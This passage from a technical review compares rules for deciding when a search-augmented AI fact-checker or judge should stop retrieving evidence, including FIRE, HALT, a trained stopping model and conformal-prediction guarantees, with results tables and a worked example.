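    reply = a verdict if confident, otherwise a query
    if reply is a verdict: return it
    evidence = evidence + search(reply)
return a verdict based on all the evidence
```

The model starts with no evidence, so its first decision depends entirely on its training. The limit N prevents the system from searching forever when a claim can't be settled.

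The model never outputs a confidence score, so a developer who finds it too confident has no threshold to raise and can only reword the instructions, which can have unexpected effects. On the BingCheck claims, GPT-4o-mini gave most of its verdicts without searching when it could write out its reasoning. When Xie and colleagues told it not to write out its reasoning, it searched at least once for most claims. The model's knowledge was the same both times, so its confidence partly reflected the prompt. The extra confidence did no harm here, since macro-F1 was 0.79 with reasoning and about 0.74 without.

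Overconfidence did cause errors elsewhere. Xie and colleagues examined 135 wrong verdicts and traced 16 to false facts in the model's memory. Another 30 involved missing, insufficient or inaccurate evidence, including cases where the model had not searched. Requiring searches did not solve the problem, because it mainly made the checker reject more true claims. Telling the model to be open-minded and less sure of itself did not help either. Overconfidence is probably most dangerous when a model judges its own answers, because the false memory that produced an answer can also make the model confident in it.

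FIRE's most useful saving comes from a separate check for repetition. A small model scores how similar consecutive queries are in meaning, and FIRE stops searching when a set number in a row (the "window" in the table) score at least 0.9. It applies the same check to the search results. The experiment used the same 631 claims as the forced searches.

| | Search cost | F1 on true claims | F1 on false claims |
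|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | $0.44 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Window of four | $0.39 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Window of three | $0.36 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Window of two | $0.29 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

A window of two cut the total from roughly 420 searches to 280, with about 117 wrong verdicts either way. Prompting the model for more varied queries did not help further. Xie and colleagues chose the window on these same claims, but the reduction is large enough that this hardly matters. SAGE could use a similar check without another call to the judge. Its threshold would need to be high, because queries that differ only in a name or a year can look alike but be about different facts.

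### Weighing another search against its cost

Low confidence suggests that a verdict may be wrong, but not that another search would correct it. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stop or Clarify?*, therefore estimate both. Their system retrieves evidence, gives a provisional verdict and searches again only if

u + g − c > T

Here u is the risk of stopping now, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system calculates it from the judge's confidence, how well the evidence covers the claim, any conflicts in the evidence and the remaining budget. The expected gain, g, is the average gain in the 20 most similar past cases in which the system searched again. The penalty for a search, c, is 0.10, and the threshold, T, is 0.56.

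Two equally uncertain verdicts can lead to different decisions, depending on how much another search helped in similar cases. Suppose the risk is 0.50. If another search brought a gain of 0.20 in similar cases, the total is 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.60, and the system searches. If the gain was only 0.10, the total is 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the system stops.

The system can't check whether its past searches corrected any verdicts, because it has no labels while it runs. It instead measures the gain from a search by how much the estimated risk fell and the quality of the evidence rose, minus the cost of the search. The cost therefore counts twice, once in g and once in c. A misleading page that makes the judge more confident also counts as a gain.

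Dong and colleagues tested the rule on verdicts, with three possible labels: supported, refuted and not enough information.

| | SciFact (300 claims) | LIAR (2,297 claims) | FEVER (19,998 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.3% | 65.4% | 64.0% |
| Best competing system | 66.7% | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Extra searches allowed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra searches made, on average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

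The system beat all its competitors, although its lead on SciFact could be due to chance. But the last row shows that the stopping rule contributed little to the results on SciFact and LIAR, where the system averaged one extra search per claim, the same as a fixed budget of one extra search would produce. FEVER was the only dataset where the system regularly stopped on some claims and continued on others.

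On SciFact, the extra search corrected 52 verdicts and made 18 correct ones wrong. Chance would produce a split this uneven well under 0.1% of the time. Even so, it's unclear how much of the system's accuracy came from searching. A version without the uncertainty estimate made no extra searches and was right on 71.0% of the claims, compared with 71.3% for the full system. Another version with no extra searches scored only 34.0%. Dong and colleagues explain that other parts of the system, including a language model that settles doubtful cases, can change a verdict without a new search. Weighing the gain from another search against the resources it uses is a sound idea, but these results don't establish that this version works.

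### Checking off the facts a question needs

Pavlíček and colleagues used a gate to check whether the evidence as a whole was sufficient, but it brought little or no gain. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) breaks that judgement into smaller ones. Roh and Han tested the method only on question answering, but it could be adapted for an AI judge.

Before the search starts, a language model reads the question and lists the expected claims, the facts that the evidence has to establish. After each round, a second model compares every new sentence with every expected claim. It labels the pair MATCH if the sentence establishes the claim, PARTIAL if it is on the right subject but doesn't establish the claim, and NULL otherwise. Each claim keeps its best label so far. The search ends when every claim has a MATCH, or after eight rounds.

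Here is an invented trace for the earlier question about the river in the birthplace of the author behind *Blade Runner*:

| Round | Best new sentence | Who wrote the novel | Where the author was born | Which river flows there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Blade Runner* adapts a novel by Philip K. Dick. | MATCH | NULL | NULL |
| 2 | Dick's family moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. | MATCH | PARTIAL | NULL |
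| 3 | Dick was born in Chicago in 1928. | MATCH | MATCH | NULL |
| 4 | The Chicago River flows through the city. | MATCH | MATCH | MATCH |

HALT stops after the fourth round. A fixed budget of three rounds would have ended the search before it found the river, and a looser rule that stops at the first MATCH would have ended it after one round. When Roh and Han tried this looser rule, it stopped in the first round on 73% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 77% of the HotpotQA questions.

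They tested HALT on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, using a small 3-billion-parameter agent that rarely stopped before its budget ran out. MuSiQue is another set of multi-hop questions. The table gives the average number of rounds and the share of answers that exactly matched the stored ones.

| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 5.5 rounds, 18.2% | 5.7 rounds, 30.6% | 5.5 rounds, 7.6% |
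| HALT | 4.6 rounds, 18.5% | 4.7 rounds, 30.5% | 5.4 rounds, 7.5% |
| Five rounds for every question | 5.0 rounds, 18.7% | 5.0 rounds, 30.9% | 5.0 rounds, 7.6% |
| Three rounds for every question | 3.0 rounds, 18.4% | 3.0 rounds, 29.4% | 3.0 rounds, 6.6% |

HALT cut the number of rounds by 17%, 18% and 2% on three datasets, with almost no change in accuracy. But fixed budgets did about as well. On 2WikiMultihopQA, giving every question three rounds matched HALT's accuracy with a third fewer searches. On the other two datasets, accuracy with three rounds was about one point lower. The agent was also wrong on most questions, and stopping early can't reduce accuracy on questions it would have got wrong anyway.

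The quality of the expected claims limits the savings. When Roh and Han took the claims from the datasets' own annotations, HALT needed only 3.5 rounds on 2WikiMultihopQA and 3.2 on HotpotQA. A developer wouldn't have those annotations for new questions. Poor claims are at least safe, since HALT never stopped early when the generated claims named none of the right subjects.

HALT may be more useful for preventing an agent from stopping too soon. A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, nearly always stopped by itself, and on 51% of the HotpotQA questions it did so while at least one expected claim still had no MATCH. When Roh and Han made it continue on those 511 questions, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Running all eight rounds gave 31.1%, so most of the benefit came from searching more. The difference of about six questions could be chance.

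All these tests used a small collection of paragraphs that included the necessary evidence. When the small agent searched the whole of Wikipedia for the HotpotQA questions, HALT stopped it early on only 6.4% of them, compared with 67.6% with the small collection, and saved just 4% of the rounds. Stopping less often is sensible here, but it suggests that HALT would save little on the open web. In a timed test on 100 questions, HALT reduced the average time from 47 seconds to 41, but its checks used more tokens than it saved.

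Adapting HALT to a judge would take some care. Suppose the answer under test is "the Hudson", which is wrong, and the expected claim is that the Hudson flows through the author's birthplace. No sentence will match that claim, and the system will search to the limit, as it will on every wrong answer. To avoid this, the claims would have to describe what to find out, as in the trace, or the labels would need a fourth option for a sentence that contradicts the claim.

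### Training a model to stop the search

Luo (2026, *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*) trained a small model to decide when Search-R1 should stop searching. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means using retrieved text to write an answer.) At each stage, the small model reads the evidence and outputs whether it is sufficient and what is missing. The search ends the first time the model's score for "sufficient" passes a threshold. This test, too, was on question answering.

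Search-R1 could have stopped at better times. In a preliminary study of 200 HotpotQA questions, it made 143 of its 523 searches (27%) when it could already have answered correctly from the evidence it had. On ten questions, it could have answered correctly earlier but finished with a wrong answer. With fixed budgets of one, two, three and four searches, it answered 34%, 43%, 46% and 47% of questions correctly, compared with 46.5% when it decided for itself when to stop.

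For the main test, on 800 other questions, Luo set the standard for success in advance. The number of searches had to fall, and the 95% interval for the change in accuracy had to exclude a loss of two percentage points or more. The stopping model met both conditions:

| 800 questions | Search-R1 alone | With the stopping model |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 2,081 | 2,004 |
| Right answers | 359 | 354 |

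Searches fell by 3.7%, and accuracy fell by 0.625 points (interval 0 to 1.25 points). Six right answers became wrong and one wrong answer became right. This saves about one search for every ten questions, not counting the computation needed to run the stopping model.

The stopping model ended the search early on 69 questions. Luo calls 27 of these stops unsafe because the evidence did not yet lead to the right answer. On the full set of 1,000 questions, 31 of 80 early stops were unsafe, and the average number of searches fell only from 2.61 to 2.52. The full set includes the 200 questions from the preliminary study, so these figures only describe the system's behaviour. Accuracy fell very little, partly because the agent would have got many of the questions with unsafe stops wrong anyway, and partly because the stopping model seldom intervened.

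Luo chose the threshold so that at least 90% of the model's decisions to stop would be right. Ten of 11 were right on the 100 questions used to choose it, but 62% were right on the 800 new questions. Eleven decisions are far too few to set a threshold, because ten right out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to almost 100%.

An early mistake also matters more than a late one, because it prevents every later check. If the evidence is still insufficient after each of three rounds and each check has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance of stopping too soon is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A version of the stopping model trained only to answer yes or no was better than the untrained version at ranking good moments to stop above bad ones, but it stopped so readily that searches fell from 2.64 to 1.43 per question and accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5%. A version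 trained to list what was missing brought accuracy back to 35.5%, with 2.39 searches per question.

### What a statistical guarantee can cover

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. Suppose a developer wants at most 10% errors and has 300 labelled cases. For each case, the developer records how unlikely the model considered the right answer, then sorts these scores from low to high and takes the 271st as the threshold. (With n cases and an error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) On a new case, the system keeps every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. The resulting set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor.

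For a judge, the set could contain "true", "false" or both, and returning both amounts to abstaining. The guarantee also applies to the average over all cases. If a fifth of the cases are hard, a judge could reach 90% by being right on 97.5% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones.

The guarantee depends on the labelled cases and the new ones being exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and go through the same procedure. Adaptive searching can break this condition. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that the guarantee survives if both sets of cases use the same stopping rule and the rule never uses the right answer. The guarantee fails if the developer sets the threshold with a fixed budget and then lets the system stop early in use. Adjusting the stopping rule afterwards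 causes a similar problem. In *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026), a study of faults in silicon wafers, refined thresholds lose the exact guarantee that the preliminary ones had. Searching the open web adds a further difficulty, because results change over time even if the developer changes nothing.

Checking an ordinary threshold after every round also lets errors accumulate, as in the 27% example. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which studies a different kind of computation, avoids this by setting one threshold in advance for the whole run. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the permitted error among the rounds. For example, an overall limit of 10% might be split to allow more errors in a late round, where the hard questions are, than in an early one.

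Their method, tested only on question answering, samples 15 answers in each round, stops when they agree closely enough, and returns a set of answers. With at least a chosen probability, that set includes the right answer if any sample did, and "Can't Answer" if none did. The method mostly met its targets, but it saved few rounds. With a limit of three rounds, GPT-4o-mini averaged 2.3 to 3.0, depending on the dataset, and its final sets averaged 2 to 20 answers. A judge would have smaller sets, since it has only two or three possible verdicts, but sampling 15 verdicts per round would cost far more than most of the searches it saved.

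Conformal methods can also filter an answer after the search has ended. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let an agent make up to three searches and write an answer, then removed the statements with the weakest links to the evidence. The filtering threshold did not affect when the agent stopped, and stopping did not certify that the evidence was sufficient. With a target of 95%, only 17% to 60% of the questions kept any part of their answer, depending on the model and dataset. An empty answer counts as fully supported, so a system can meet a demanding target largely by returning empty answers. The study used only 60 questions per dataset.

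### The rule proposed for SAGE

Badshah and colleagues suggest three ways to make SAGE stop by itself, but have tested none of them. The simplest is to stop when the reflection marks the evidence as sufficient and consecutive rounds bring little new information. Requiring both signals should prevent some early stops, because a search that keeps returning the same useless page would bring little new information but still leave the evidence insufficient. This would add little work, since the reflection would only have to include a yes or no.

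Their second suggestion is to train the reflection step to give a sufficiency score that matches how often the evidence is sufficient. The third is a conformal rule that stops the search when the estimated risk that the verdict will change falls below a set level. That risk is easier to measure than sufficiency, because a developer can see whether the verdict changes without knowing the right answer. But a stable verdict can still be wrong. If every search returns the same misleading snippet, as in the *City of God* example, the judge may reject a true claim after each round, and the risk of a change will look very low.

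A developer can test any of these rules on the saved verdicts from the four-round run described in the previous section, with no new searches. A fair test compares each rule with a fixed budget close to the rule's average number of rounds. For example, a rule that averages two rounds should give more correct verdicts than running exactly two rounds on every answer. As with a fixed budget, the final check needs fresh answers.
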